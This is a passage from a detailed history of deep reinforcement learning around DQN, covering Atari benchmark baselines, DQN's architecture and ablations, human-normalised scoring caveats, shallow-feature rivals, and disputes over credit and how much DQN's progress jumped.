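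The slot-car program used deep reinforcement learning from pixels three years before DQN. On the website *data efficient rl*, Riedmiller's group calls the program one of the first deep reinforcement learning agents to learn on a real system. *From Pixels to Torques* (2015), a paper from outside the group, lists the slot car alongside the Atari work among the "first promising results" in fully autonomous learning.

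But the reward had no influence on which visual features the program learned. An autoencoder is trained to reproduce its input image, so its features mostly describe whatever fills most of the picture. A four-pixel ball takes up less than 0.1% of an 84 × 84 image, so an autoencoder could leave it out and still reproduce the image accurately, although nothing in Breakout matters more. Mnih and colleagues drew the same contrast with their own network, which learned its features and Q-values together and could therefore learn features that mattered for choosing actions.

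Koutnik, Cuccu and colleagues (2013) came closer to learning from pixels by reward alone in *Evolving Large-Scale Neural Networks for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which they presented that July, a few months before the first DQN paper. Their network, which had more than a million weights, drove a car in a racing simulator using video images from the driver's viewpoint.

They generated many networks, let each one drive, kept the best and varied them. They judged each network only by its performance over the whole drive, and used no Q-values or backpropagation. Evolving a million weights one by one is impractical, so they evolved a much smaller set of coefficients and computed all the weights from those, much as a compressed photograph stores wave patterns instead of pixels.

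That also limited the method, because evolution gets only one number to learn from after a drive of a thousand decisions. The result covered one driving game, not dozens of different games. Schmidhuber, a co-author, later cited this work to dispute how new DQN was.

### The Atari benchmark

Researchers could not compare progress on Riedmiller's cars and poles with progress on the evolved driver, because the tasks had no common scale. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) supplied one by connecting an Atari 2600 emulator to a standard interface that gives a learning program the screen, the score and 18 joystick actions. People outside AI research had designed the console's more than 500 games, so researchers could not tailor the tests to their own methods.

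The emulator also let programs gather experience faster. The console shows 60 frames a second, while the emulator can produce up to 6,000. Ten million frames, the number Mnih and colleagues used to train DQN, would take 46 hours on the original console but as little as 28 minutes on the emulator, not counting the time the program needs to learn.

Bellemare and colleagues tested established methods to set baseline scores for later researchers. They used Sarsa, which is closely related to Q-learning but computes its target from the action the program actually takes next instead of the one it rates best. It estimated values with a weighted sum of features. The simplest feature set divided the screen into 16 × 14 tiles and recorded which of 128 colours appeared in each, for a total of 28,672 features. A richer set, BASS, used only eight colours but added every pair of features, about 1.6 million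 in all, so the program could detect combinations such as a green object in one place and a red one in another. Other sets tried to identify objects, grouped similar screens together, or read the console's memory directly.

The methods were tuned on five games and then tested on 50 others. Each trial had 5,000 games of training and 500 of testing. In 40 of the 55 games, at least one learner beat simple baselines such as random play or pressing the same button throughout. In Tennis, the best policy was to avoid losing points by never serving.

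Bellemare and colleagues also recorded a beginner who had never played on an Atari 2600 playing a few games. The best learning program beat this person in all five games the researchers chose to show. In Seaquest, an underwater shooting game, it scored 665 points to the beginner's 156. A journalist could have reported in 2012 that a program outplayed humans at Atari, but the claim would have been misleading.

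Mnih and colleagues used a much stronger human player for comparison, which makes the same kind of program look weak. Their paper lists the scores for linear Sarsa and for Contingency, an improved version also from 2012 that added features for the part of the screen the player controls. The last column below puts the better of the two on the human-normalised scale.

| Game | Random play | Linear Sarsa | Contingency | Expert human | Better learner, human-normalised |
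|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 996 | 1,743 | 7,456 | 20% |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 5.2 | 6 | 31 | 16% |
| Enduro | 0 | 129 | 159 | 368 | 43% |
| Pong | −20.4 | −19 | −17 | −3 | 20% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 614 | 960 | 18,900 | 4% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 665 | 723 | 28,010 | 2% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 268 | 3,690 | 3% |

Most people measure DQN's leap from these scores. The median in the last column is 16%, but the percentages depend heavily on which human sets the 100% mark. If it were Bellemare and colleagues' beginner, the linear learner's 665 points in Seaquest would come to about 1,160% instead of 2%.

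The size of the leap also depends on which earlier programs are used for comparison. Bellemare and colleagues tested search programs that used the emulator to try out moves before making them. In 49 of the 55 games, search beat both the learning programs and the simple baselines. One search method scored 290,700 in Asterix, compared with 987 for the best learning program. But search took about 15 seconds to choose each action, or some 15 hours for five minutes of play, and it needed a perfect copy of the game.

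Matthew Hausknecht, Risto Miikkulainen and Peter Stone had also achieved some high scores by evolving a separate network for each game. With a hand-engineered object detector, these networks scored 52 in Breakout and 19 in Pong, both better than DeepMind's human expert. Without the detector, they scored 4 and −16. Mnih and colleagues objected that the higher scores each came from a single best game, and that the method relied on finding a fixed sequence of moves that exploited the game, which a little randomness would probably disrupt.

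Even for learners alone, there was hardly a trend to extrapolate. The oldest of these feature sets dated from 2010, and both columns of learners' scores in the table come from work published in 2012. Contingency scored higher than Sarsa in six of the seven games, but two results from the same year cannot give a reliable yearly rate of improvement. DQN's jump on Atari may have been large, but nobody can say with confidence how many years of earlier progress it equals.

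Bellemare and colleagues, who built the Atari benchmark, did not think success was far off. They called general competence at the games "attainable in a short time-frame", though they thought it would need new breakthroughs. They suggested moving on to the Commodore 64 and then to Nintendo consoles once programs had mastered the Atari.

### Graphics cards and ImageNet

Meanwhile, training large networks on images had become much cheaper. Graphics processors, designed for video games, perform the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, which is what a convolutional network needs. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, with about 60 million weights, on two consumer graphics cards in under a week. Its error rate in the ImageNet image-recognition contest was about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up.

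For DeepMind's Atari programme, Mnih and colleagues ran their convolutions on Krizhevsky's graphics-card code, and they cropped the Atari screen to a square only because that code required square images. They also followed the general method of vision research, in which they fed in raw pixels, made many small weight updates that each took little computation, and let the network learn its own features.

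DQN would have been far slower to train on the hardware of TD-Gammon's time. TD-Gammon's 40-unit network needed about 8,000 multiplications to evaluate a position, while the 2013 DQN needs about 3 million to evaluate a screen. DQN took around half an hour to make 50,000 updates, and a full training run took many times longer. If Schmidhuber's estimate of progress in computing per dollar is right and the growth was steady, the same money bought about 3,300 times as much computing in 2013 as in 1992, so each half-hour of training would have taken roughly two months or more in 1992.

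For 2005, when Riedmiller published NFQ, the same calculation gives about eleven hours. That is slow, but a laboratory with good reason to expect success could probably have managed it. Hardware can therefore explain why nobody built DQN in the 1990s, but it explains the years just before 2013 less convincingly. ImageNet also changed what researchers had reason to believe by showing that a large network trained on raw pixels could beat features that experts had spent years designing. Mnih and colleagues wrote that successes of this kind motivated their approach.

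### Accumulation or a stall

The case for slow accumulation rests on a continuous line of work. Lin replayed stored experience in the early 1990s. Riedmiller's neural fitted Q iteration (NFQ) refitted a network to stored experience in 2005, and he and Lange extended the approach to images in 2010. "Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning", the 2013 DQN paper that Riedmiller wrote with six others, describes NFQ as perhaps the most similar earlier work. Someone who had followed this work closely would have recognised most of DQN's design.

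But only a small group was following it. Most of the field had moved to linear methods, whose best scores on Atari in 2012 were far below those of a good player. Researchers had made that move because nobody had proved that Q-learning with a neural network would converge, and there was still no proof when DQN was built. DQN's designers controlled the instability with practical techniques, chiefly experience replay. The large convolutional networks, the code to run them and the confidence that they would work all came from image recognition.

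The stall therefore explains the date of the breakthrough better than the accumulated work does, though that work explains much of the design. Volodymyr Mnih, whose 2013 doctoral thesis at Toronto was about labelling aerial photographs by machine learning, was the first author of a paper with Riedmiller that presented a program that learned seven Atari games from the screen. If reinforcement learning's own progress had set the pace, the obvious next step after the slot car would have been a somewhat harder visual task using the same two-stage method.

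## The deep Q-network and its Atari results, 2013 to 2015

DQN used a single network to interpret the screen and estimate Q-values, and trained the whole network from rewards. DeepMind published two versions. The first, in the 2013 workshop paper, learned seven games. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues presented the second in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature* in February 2015. It had a larger network, a target network and more training, and it was applied to 49 games. Riedmiller co-authored both papers, and Bellemare, who had led the work on the Atari benchmark, co-authored the second.

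### From the screen to a joystick move

The Atari console could display only a few moving objects at once, so some games draw certain objects in even frames and others in odd ones. A single frame may lack an enemy that a human player sees flickering. The 2015 version sets each pixel to the higher of its values in the current and previous frames. It then converts the picture to greyscale, shrinks it to 84 × 84 pixels and stacks the four latest pictures.

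The program chooses an action only on every fourth frame and repeats it in between, so it makes 15 decisions a second. Running the emulator takes much less computation than running the network, so the program can play about four times as many games in the same time. The 2013 version used every third frame in Space Invaders, because the lasers blinked at a rate that made them invisible on every fourth. No other setting differed between games.

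The 2015 network has three convolutional layers, with 32, 64 and 64 filters. They reduce the stack of pictures to a 7 × 7 grid with 64 numbers at each position. A layer of 512 units takes in the whole grid, and the output layer computes Q-values from the results. For a game that uses all 18 joystick actions, these layer sizes give about 1.7 million weights, compared with 0.7 million for the 2013 network.

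The network has one output for each action, so DQN can compare 18 actions by running it once. NFQ and the slot-car program took the action as an extra input, so they had to run the network once for each action. DQN's design also saves computation in training, because every Q-learning target needs the highest Q-value in the next state.

DQN takes a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. During training, $\varepsilon$ falls steadily from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and then stays there. Mnih and colleagues set it to 0.05 in tests.

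### Training the network

After each decision, the program stores the state, the action, the reward and the next state. It keeps the latest million of these steps, or about 18.5 hours of play. After every fourth step, it draws 32 at random and updates the network once, so it trains on each stored step about eight times before discarding it.

Besides letting the network reuse steps, the memory adds variety to its training, because successive steps are nearly identical. Mixing in older steps also weakens a feedback loop. If the network starts moving left more often, its new experience will come mostly from the left side of the screen, which could distort its other estimates, but the older steps in memory still cover the right side.

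Each update reduces this loss, averaged over the 32 steps:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2\right]$$

The loss is the squared difference between the target and the current estimate. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, $\theta$ stands for the current weights, and $\theta^-$ stands for the target network's weights. Each update changes only $\theta$, and the program copies $\theta$ into $\theta^-$ every 10,000 steps, so the target for any given step stays the same between copies.

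Freezing the target slows the runaway growth that can occur in Q-learning, but it does not remove the cause. In the earlier two-state example, the target for state A was 1.98$w$, and $w$ grew from 1 to about 11,500 in 100 updates. If the program refreshes a frozen copy every 100 updates, the first target stays at 1.98 and $w$ settles there. The next target is 1.98 × 1.98, or 3.92. After 1,000 updates, $w$ has grown to about 926, whereas without the frozen copy it would have 41 digits. Mnih and colleagues claimed only that the target network makes divergence "much more unlikely".

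During training, DQN also sets every positive reward to 1 and every negative one to −1, so that the same learning rate works in every game. The drawback is that large and small rewards then count the same. The 2015 version limits the errors too, so an error of 20 changes the weights no more than an error of 1. It also treats the loss of a life as the end of an episode.

The resulting Q-values can be easy to interpret. In one Pong sequence, the paddle had to move up to meet the approaching ball. The network's value for "up" stayed near 0.7, while its value for "down" fell to −0.9, close to the −1 reward for losing a point.

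But DQN's Q-values are generally too high. The target uses the highest estimate in the next state, which is often the one with the largest upward error. Suppose 18 actions are all worth 0 and the errors in their estimates are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The highest estimate will average 17/19, or about 0.89. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), van Hasselt, Guez and Silver found overestimates in all 49 games. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's scores fell when the overestimation set in.

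### How much it played

Mnih and colleagues report training for 50 million frames, or around 38 days of game experience, but 50 million frames at 60 a second last less than ten days. The figures agree if the 50 million are counted as decisions of four frames each, as they are in CleanRL, a collection of reference programs for reinforcement learning. That makes 200 million frames, or about 926 hours of play per game. If the 2013 paper counted in the same way, its 10 million frames were 185 hours of play, not 46.

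Training on one game took 12 to 14 days on a single graphics processor, according to *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015), or about a week, according to Van Hasselt and colleagues. All 49 games therefore took between one and two years of processor time, which a company could easily provide by running several processors at once. Mnih and colleagues used further runs to choose the settings, searching informally on five games (Pong, Breakout, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Beam Rider), and then used the same settings for all 49.

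The table shows where each part of the program came from.

| Part of DQN | Earlier form | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning target | Watkins, 1989 | Inherited |
| Random exploration | Standard practice | Inherited |
| Repeating each action for several frames | Earlier Atari programs | Inherited |
| Convolutional network | Image recognition | Inherited, but now trained by Q-learning |
| Replay memory | Lin, early 1990s | Adapted: a million steps from raw images, in small random batches |
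| One output per action | NFQ took the action as an input | Adapted |
| Target network (2015) | NFQ fixed all its targets for each round of training | Adapted |
| Clipping of rewards and errors | None cited | New |

*DQN and Atari Games* (Parr, 2025), a set of lecture slides, describes the target network as a step towards fitted Q-iteration, the family of methods that includes NFQ, although it is often treated as DQN's own invention. NFQ went through its entire memory hundreds of times between changes of target, whereas DQN makes 2,500 small updates. This made the idea practical for a large network.

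### Seven games in 2013

In their first paper, in 2013, Mnih and colleagues compared DQN with the two linear learners from 2012, Sarsa and Contingency. The percentages below use that paper's scores for random play and for its human expert.

| Game | DQN's average score | DQN, human-normalised | Better 2012 learner, human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 168 | 560% | 16% |
| Pong | 20 | 232% | 20% |
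| Enduro | 470 | 128% | 43% |
| Beam Rider | 4,092 | 53% | 20% |
| Space Invaders | 581 | 11% | 3% |
| Q*bert | 1,952 | 10% | 4% |
| Seaquest | 1,705 | 6% | 2% |

DQN beat both learners in all seven games and the human expert in three. The median score rose from 16% to 53%. The paper's abstract reports that DQN beat earlier approaches in only six games, because that comparison includes the networks that Hausknecht and colleagues had evolved. One of those networks used a hand-engineered object detector to score 1,720 in Space Invaders, where DQN's highest score in a single game was 1,075.

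DQN did best in games where a good move quickly earns points. It scored far below the expert in Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, which Mnih and colleagues said require strategies that extend over long periods. It still more than doubled the earlier learners' scores in all three.

The paper also addressed the fear of divergence that had kept most researchers away from neural networks. Scores fluctuated widely during training, but the average predicted Q-value rose smoothly, and the estimates did not diverge in any of the experiments. Results from seven games did not prove that the method was stable in general, but they were probably more persuasive than the theoretical examples of failure to anyone deciding whether to try it.

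### Forty-nine games in 2015

In *Nature*, Mnih and colleagues reported that DQN beat the best earlier learners in 43 of 49 games. It scored more than 75% of the human tester's level in 29 games, which they counted as "broadly comparable with or superior to" the tester's performance. DQN matched or beat the tester in 23 of those 29, according to the full scores, which Van Hasselt and colleagues reprint. The other six, such as Q*bert at 78% and Ice Hockey at 79%, count as human-level only because the threshold is below 100%.

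| Game | Random play | Human tester | DQN | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,298 | 42,684 | 2,539% |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 4.3 | 71.8 | 1,708% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327% |
| Fishing Derby | −91.7 | 5.5 | −0.8 | 94% |
| Gravitar | 173 | 2,672 | 307 | 5% |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 1,788 | 3% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,367 | 0 | 0% |

In Breakout, random play scored 1.7 points, the tester scored 31.8, and DQN scored 401.2. DQN therefore beat random play by 399.5 points and the tester beat it by 30.1, so DQN's margin was 13.27 times the tester's, or 1,327%. DQN had learned to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall, so that the ball bounced around behind it and destroyed many bricks without further help.

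The 2,539% in Video Pinball is less impressive, because the tester scored only about 1,040 points more than random play. In raw points, DQN scored about two and a half times as much as the tester. Games like this inflate the 241% mean over all 49 games. Video Pinball, Boxing and Breakout account for nearly half of it. The median, 93.5%, better reflects typical performance.

DQN scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores a series of rooms full of traps, because it had no rewards to learn from. A comment under *deep q networks explained*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the first reward comes only after several obstacles, so random play almost never reaches it. If a reward required ten particular choices in a row from 18 actions, random play would find it about once in 3.6 trillion attempts. Until the program reaches a reward, every reward in its replay memory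 is zero, so replaying those memories can't teach it which actions lead to one.

Tennis is one of the six games in which DQN did not beat earlier work. OpenCodePapers' *atari games on atari 2600 tennis*, a table of published results, lists the best linear learner's score as −0.1. DQN scored about −2.5 and the human tester −8.9. The linear learner's score is 159% on the human-normalised scale, but the best policy it found was never to serve, so a program can score well above "human level" in Tennis while hardly playing the game.

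### The human tester

The 100% mark for each game was the average score of one professional games tester, who practised for about two hours and then played around 20 episodes of up to five minutes each. Mnih and colleagues ran the same emulator at normal speed, with the sound off so that the tester had no information that DQN lacked, and did not allow pausing, saving or reloading. This was a controlled comparison of scores but not of learning speed, because DQN had played each game for more than 450 times as long as the tester had practised it.

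The random baseline chose an action ten times a second, about as fast as a person can press the fire button. When the researchers let it choose 60 times a second, DQN's human-normalised score changed by more than 5% in only six games, and DQN scored far above the human tester in all six.

The human baseline mattered more. The 2013 paper used the median score after about two hours of play. By 2015, the human score had risen from −3 to 9.3 in Pong and fallen from 3,690 to 1,652 in Space Invaders. The five-minute limit may explain part of that fall, but the lower score also made human level easier to reach. DQN's 1,976 points in Space Invaders in 2015 come to 121% on that year's scale, but only about half the 2013 human score.

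An Atari game always responds to the same moves in the same way, so a program could do well by memorising a long sequence of moves without learning how to play. To guard against this, Mnih and colleagues began each test game with a random delay and made 5% of DQN's moves random. Nair and colleagues used a harder test, running DQN from 100 starting points per game taken from a human professional's play. Each run lasted up to 30 minutes of play, including the human's part.

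When games started from unfamiliar positions, DQN's median fell from 93.5% to 47.5%, and the number of games in which it reached 75% fell from 29 to 19. In Asterix, it went from 70% to slightly worse than random play. In Video Pinball, its best game by the original measure, it scored about the same as random play, although the human player scored even less. In Breakout, it still scored 1,149%. The longer games and new human scores account for some of these changes, but the test shows that DQN's "human-level" performance depended partly on starting from familiar positions. The results do not suggest that DQN had merely memorised its games, since its 47.5% is still far above the linear learners' 16%, although the 16% was measured on only seven games and from the usual starts.

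### Removing the parts

Mnih and colleagues ran ablations on five games to find out which parts of DQN mattered. They switched replay and the target network on and off in every combination. In a separate test, they kept both but replaced the deep network with a single linear layer. Each version trained for 10 million frames, a fifth of the usual amount, at three different learning rates. Brunskill (2019) collects the scores in *Lecture 6*.

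| Game | Linear, with replay and target network | Deep, with neither | Deep, with target network | Deep, with replay | Deep, with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 62 | 29 | 141 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 2,345 | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,102 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 656 | 275 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 301 | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

Replay, which was more than twenty years old, made the biggest difference in most of these games. In Breakout, adding replay alone to the deep network produced 76% of the gain from adding both replay and the target network, while adding the target network alone produced 2%. Kumaran and Hassabis put replay first among the features that made DQN work, and Brunskill calls it "hugely important".

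In Seaquest, by contrast, the target network alone helped more than replay alone, and about half of the total gain appeared only when the program had both. In River Raid and Space Invaders, 32% and 24% of the gain required both. This may be because replay and the target network address different sources of instability. Replay changes which steps the network trains on, and the target network stops the targets from moving after every update.

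These techniques were not enough without the deep network. A linear learner that used both scored 3 in Breakout, 656 in Seaquest and 301 in Space Invaders, close to the 5, 665 and 271 that linear Sarsa had achieved in 2012. The deep network without the techniques also scored 3 in Breakout, about the same as random play, but with them it scored 317.

The deep network with replay but no target network is essentially the 2013 design with a larger network. It scored 241 in Breakout and 831 in Enduro, where the best earlier learners had managed 6 and 159. So most of the improvement over earlier learners in those games did not depend on the target network, the one major addition of 2015. The older methods were enough once someone combined them with a large convolutional network and trained it for long enough. The agent in *Nature* had new capabilities, but the ablations support Schmidhuber's description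 of it as traditional reinforcement learning with deeper networks. *Rainbow* (2017), a study of improvements to DQN, also credits the combination of Q-learning, convolutional networks and replay with starting the field's run of successes.

The researchers had tuned the complete system on three of the five games in these experiments, which may have put the reduced versions at a disadvantage. Each score is also the best average from any evaluation during training, so brief peaks count. Neither problem could plausibly explain a difference between 3 and 317, but the target network's smaller effects are less certain. The ablations also did not measure the effect of clipping the rewards, or how well an older, smaller neural network would have done with the same amount of training.

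### The size of the jump

DQN's lead over earlier learners varied widely between games. In Fishing Derby, the best learner of 2012 had scored −89.5, according to OpenCodePapers, or 2% on the human-normalised scale. DQN reached 94%. In Boxing, the earlier learner had already scored 44 against the human tester's 4.3, according to OpenCodePapers' *atari games on atari 2600 boxing*. That is about 1,045%, so linear learners were far above "human level" in Boxing before DQN existed. DQN raised the score to 1,708%.

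On the seven games of 2013, with that year's human scores as the scale throughout, the median score was 8% for Sarsa, 16% for Contingency, 53% for the first DQN and 82% for the second. The last figure is probably a little low, because the test conditions changed slightly between the two DQN papers and the five-minute limit of 2015 held down the score in Enduro. The median rose 66 percentage points from Contingency to the second DQN in under three years, about eight times the 8-point difference between Sarsa and Contingency.

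To convert this into years of progress, we need a rate of progress for the period before DQN, which we can calculate only from Sarsa and Contingency. They were published half a year apart or less, but could count as two years apart if we go by the age of the oldest linear features. The table applies AI Impacts' method to both gaps, with about 1.4 years elapsed by the first DQN and 2.6 by the second.

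| Assumed gap between Sarsa and Contingency | Assumed trend | First DQN, years ahead of trend | Second DQN, years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | Straight line | 7.7 | 13.8 |
| Two years | Steady growth | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Half a year | Straight line | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Half a year | Steady growth | −0.5 | −1.4 |

The bottom row, which puts DQN behind schedule, is based on scores continuing to double every six months. That would have taken the median to almost 600% by February 2015, and nobody had reason to expect that from two data points. The top row is also weak, because it is based on linear learners continuing to gain four points a year when they might have been close to their limit. Only one of the eight figures exceeds AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, and it depends on treating two sets of results published in the same year as two years apart.

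## The first dispute over the Atari results, 2015 to 2017

In the abstract of its *Nature* paper, DeepMind called DQN the first artificial agent able to learn to excel at a diverse array of challenging tasks. Schmidhuber published a note disputing some of the abstract's claims and listing earlier work. In *Google DeepMind's new Video Game AI*, Ben Goertzel, who researches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines as broadly capable as people, called the program "good solid work" but did not see a breakthrough. Mike James, who writes about programming, saw a familiar combination of standard techniques.

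In 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning about the dangers of advanced AI, argued that DeepMind had found one big insight that made expertise in particular games unnecessary. Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce future suffering, replied that few people had been trying hard to build programs that played Atari games well.

These people were arguing about three different things: who deserves credit for DQN, how big an improvement it was, and whether it has any bearing on AGI. Settling one does little to settle the others. Old techniques can produce a huge gain in performance, and so can more data or computing power without any new idea. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) called DQN "a big breakthrough" and, without contradiction, attributed it to combining standard reinforcement learning techniques with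 deep networks.

### Who did it first

In their 2013 DQN paper, Mnih and colleagues claimed to have built the first deep learning model to learn control policies directly from high-dimensional sensory input using reinforcement learning. *On Learning to Think* (Schmidhuber, 2015) made the same claim, in nearly the same words, for a car-driving network from Schmidhuber's own group. That network came out about five months before the DQN paper, so on dates alone his claim is stronger.

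But he also specified that the network learned without separate training of its visual system. This excludes the slot-car program of 2010, so who was first depends on which conditions are applied.

| What the program had to do | Earliest of these programs |
|---|---|
| Learn to act from camera images, by any method | Slot-car program, 2010 |
| Learn both vision and control from reward | Evolved car driver, July 2013 |
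| Do so with Q-values and backpropagation | DQN, December 2013 |
| Reach a human tester's level in more than 20 games with one design | DQN, 2015 |

The *Nature* abstract made a claim of the last kind. The evolved driver does not refute it, because it learned only one game.

Schmidhuber also argued that DQN was very similar to TD-Gammon and used "over 20-year-old methods". That description is accurate for Q-learning and experience replay but less accurate for the rest of the design, because neural fitted Q iteration, which he names as DQN's method, dates from 2005, and DeepMind changed it considerably. Unlike DQN, TD-Gammon was programmed with the rules of its game and used inputs that Tesauro had chosen by hand.

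In his 2022 history of the field, Schmidhuber acknowledges that writing prominently about his own team's work may seem a conflict of interest, but he considers it his duty because he believes he knows the history better than others. He also had ties to DeepMind, and joked in answers collected in FastML's *Juergen Schmidhuber's answers from the Reddit AMA* that the company had become a retirement home for his former students.

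### Matching DQN without a deep network

The best evidence on how much DQN's deep network contributed came ten months after the *Nature* paper. In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015) asked how much of DQN's success came from what its network learned and how much from knowledge its designers had built into the network's structure. They tried to put the same knowledge into fixed features, then trained a linear learner on them with Sarsa, the method behind the 2012 baselines.

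Liang and colleagues started with position. BASS, one of the 2012 feature sets, tied each pair of colours to particular tiles of the screen. A learner using it would have to discover separately, for every place its ship could be, that a missile just above the ship is dangerous. A convolutional network avoids this problem because it applies the same filters everywhere. Liang's team copied this with features such as "a yellow pixel three tiles below a red one, anywhere on the screen". Talvitie and Bowling had already introduced such features in *Pairwise Relative Offset Features for Atari 2600 Games* and found that they improved on existing baselines in a wide variety of games.

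With this one change, the new learner won at Pong by 20 points to 15 on average after 5,000 games of training, the same amount as in 2012. The older learners had rarely scored more than a few points. The new one beat all four of the original feature sets in 41 of 53 Atari games.

DQN also receives four successive images, so it can detect movement. Liang and colleagues therefore added features that compare the current screen with the one five frames earlier. DQN's small filters are well suited to detecting the small shapes in Atari games, so the team also grouped neighbouring pixels of the same colour into "blobs", a crude way to find objects. The full set, called Blob-PROST, has about 115 million possible features, but most never occur.

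| Game | Best linear learner, 2012 | Relative positions | With movement | With blobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −19.2 | 10.9 | 18.9 | 20.1 |
| Breakout | 5.2 | 7.1 | 15.0 | 46.7 |
| Enduro | 129 | 35 | 208 | 257 |
| Q*bert | 614 | 3,648 | 3,609 | 6,947 |
| Seaquest | 665 | 1,366 | 1,637 | 1,664 |
| Asterix | 987 | 8,194 | 8,929 | 4,401 |

The last three columns are averages over 24 separate training runs of 200 million frames each, the same length as DQN's. Blobs halved the score in Asterix, perhaps because they merged objects that the program needed to tell apart.

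DeepMind had published only one training run per game, so Liang and colleagues could not properly compare averages. They instead took the middle-scoring of their 24 runs in each game and found that it beat DQN in 21 of 49 games. A second run of DQN would have beaten the first in about half the games, 24 or 25, so 21 is within the range expected by chance. But the middle runs reached 75% of the human tester's level in only 20 games, compared with 29 for DQN. Liang and colleagues concluded that their method was competitive but "likely slightly worse overall".

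Counting wins also hides how large some of the losses were. Blob-PROST averaged 47 in Breakout and 723 in Space Invaders, where DQN scored 401 and 1,976. On the seven games of the 2013 paper, using that year's human scores, Blob-PROST's median is 36%, compared with 16% for the better 2012 learner and 82% for the second DQN, so the shallow features close less than a third of the gap between the other two. The two comparisons differ so much partly because seven games are a small sample, and partly because Blob-PROST scored several times as high as DQN in other games, such as Gravitar, Frostbite and Krull.

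### Problems with the original scores

Liang and colleagues also criticised DeepMind for measuring DQN with a single training run per game, which cannot show how much results vary between runs. The scores from Blob-PROST's 24 runs of Breakout had a standard deviation of 45.7, almost as large as their average.

DeepMind had also tested the network every 4 million frames, or 50 times in a full run, and reported the version that did best. If a network's skill only fluctuated around a constant level, following a bell curve, the best of 50 independent tests would average about 2.2 standard deviations above that level. Reporting the best version can also hide a later collapse. In the game Up 'n Down, many of Liang and colleagues' own runs improved steadily and then suddenly got much worse.

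DeepMind also gave DQN two pieces of extra information: which joystick actions had distinct effects in each game, and when it had lost a life. Liang and colleagues used only the first for their comparison. Their results against DQN became slightly better when they stopped using the action information, so it was probably not a great advantage.

Another complaint was that the 2012 learners had trained on much less data. Their 5,000 games could last at most 90 million frames in total, less than half of DQN's 200 million. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) lists Blob-PROST's scores at several points in training, which gives a rough idea of how much this matters. In Alien, Amidar, Assault, Asterix and Asteroids, going from 50 million to 200 million frames raised the score by between 11% and 61%. Gains of that size are too small to explain the difference in Breakout, where the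 2012 learner scored 5 points and DQN scored 401.

### How much the shallow features explain

Blob-PROST achieved much of DQN's performance with the same fixed list of features for every game, which weakens the idea that DQN did well mainly because it discovered clever features for each one. Machado (2016) wrote in a later blog post, *The Success of DQN in Shallow RL*, that this had surprised the team, and that the knowledge built into DQN's structure explained a big part of its results.

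The shallow method, Blob-PROST, also needed less computing power. On an ordinary processor, it ran at between 280 and 1,500 frames a second, while DQN ran at about 20. Processing 200 million frames would take Blob-PROST between a day and a half and just over eight days, but would take DQN almost four months. A graphics processor cut DQN's time to about a week. So DQN depended on the new hardware, but a shallow method could achieve a good part of its Atari performance without it.

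If someone had thought of these features in 2012, DQN's lead would have looked much smaller. The 2012 scores therefore understated what simple methods could do, and the jump in the record partly reflected how little work had gone into the baselines. A forecaster at the time could not have known this, because only the published scores were available.

Liang and colleagues had a large advantage over anyone working in 2012 because they could study DQN. Each of their three improvements copies a property of DQN's network, and they knew from DQN's scores how much improvement was possible. Their features also suit Atari's graphics, which have 128 colours and objects drawn in solid blocks, and would be of little use on photographs. DQN's designers did not have to specify what an object looks like. Liang and colleagues said they did not intend to diminish DQN's importance, and Machado called it "a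 major milestone".

### Yudkowsky's argument from insight

In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016), Yudkowsky used the Atari result in a long-running argument with the economist Robin Hanson about how AI will advance. Yudkowsky thought that one project could get far ahead of the world through a single insight. Hanson expected progress to be spread across many groups that build on and trade each other's work. Hanson, who had spent nine years as an AI researcher, said he had never seen a choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices (quoted in Tomasik, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*).

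Yudkowsky pointed out that there had been no industry of separate companies building a player for each Atari game. DeepMind had not needed experts on every game, because it was easier to have one learning system recreate their expertise from scratch. Hanson had doubted that this kind of event would happen. He replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias, where he and Yudkowsky mainly disagreed about Go.

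Yudkowsky is right that DQN used the same design for every game and needed no expertise in individual games. But the same is true of most of the programs it beat, so it had hardly any specialised expertise to replace. The 2012 linear learners also used general features and the same settings in every game. Yudkowsky also wrote that DQN had learned superhuman play on dozens of games, but it matched or beat a single professional tester in 23 games, with a separately trained network for each.

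The shallow features give some support to Hanson's side. A weighted sum of features is a very different architecture from a deep network, yet it came fairly close once researchers got the details right. A small academic team did this in less than a year. But the team could learn from DeepMind's published design, so we can't tell from this episode how long DeepMind's lead would have lasted if it had kept the design secret.

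### Tomasik's reply and Ms. Pac-Man

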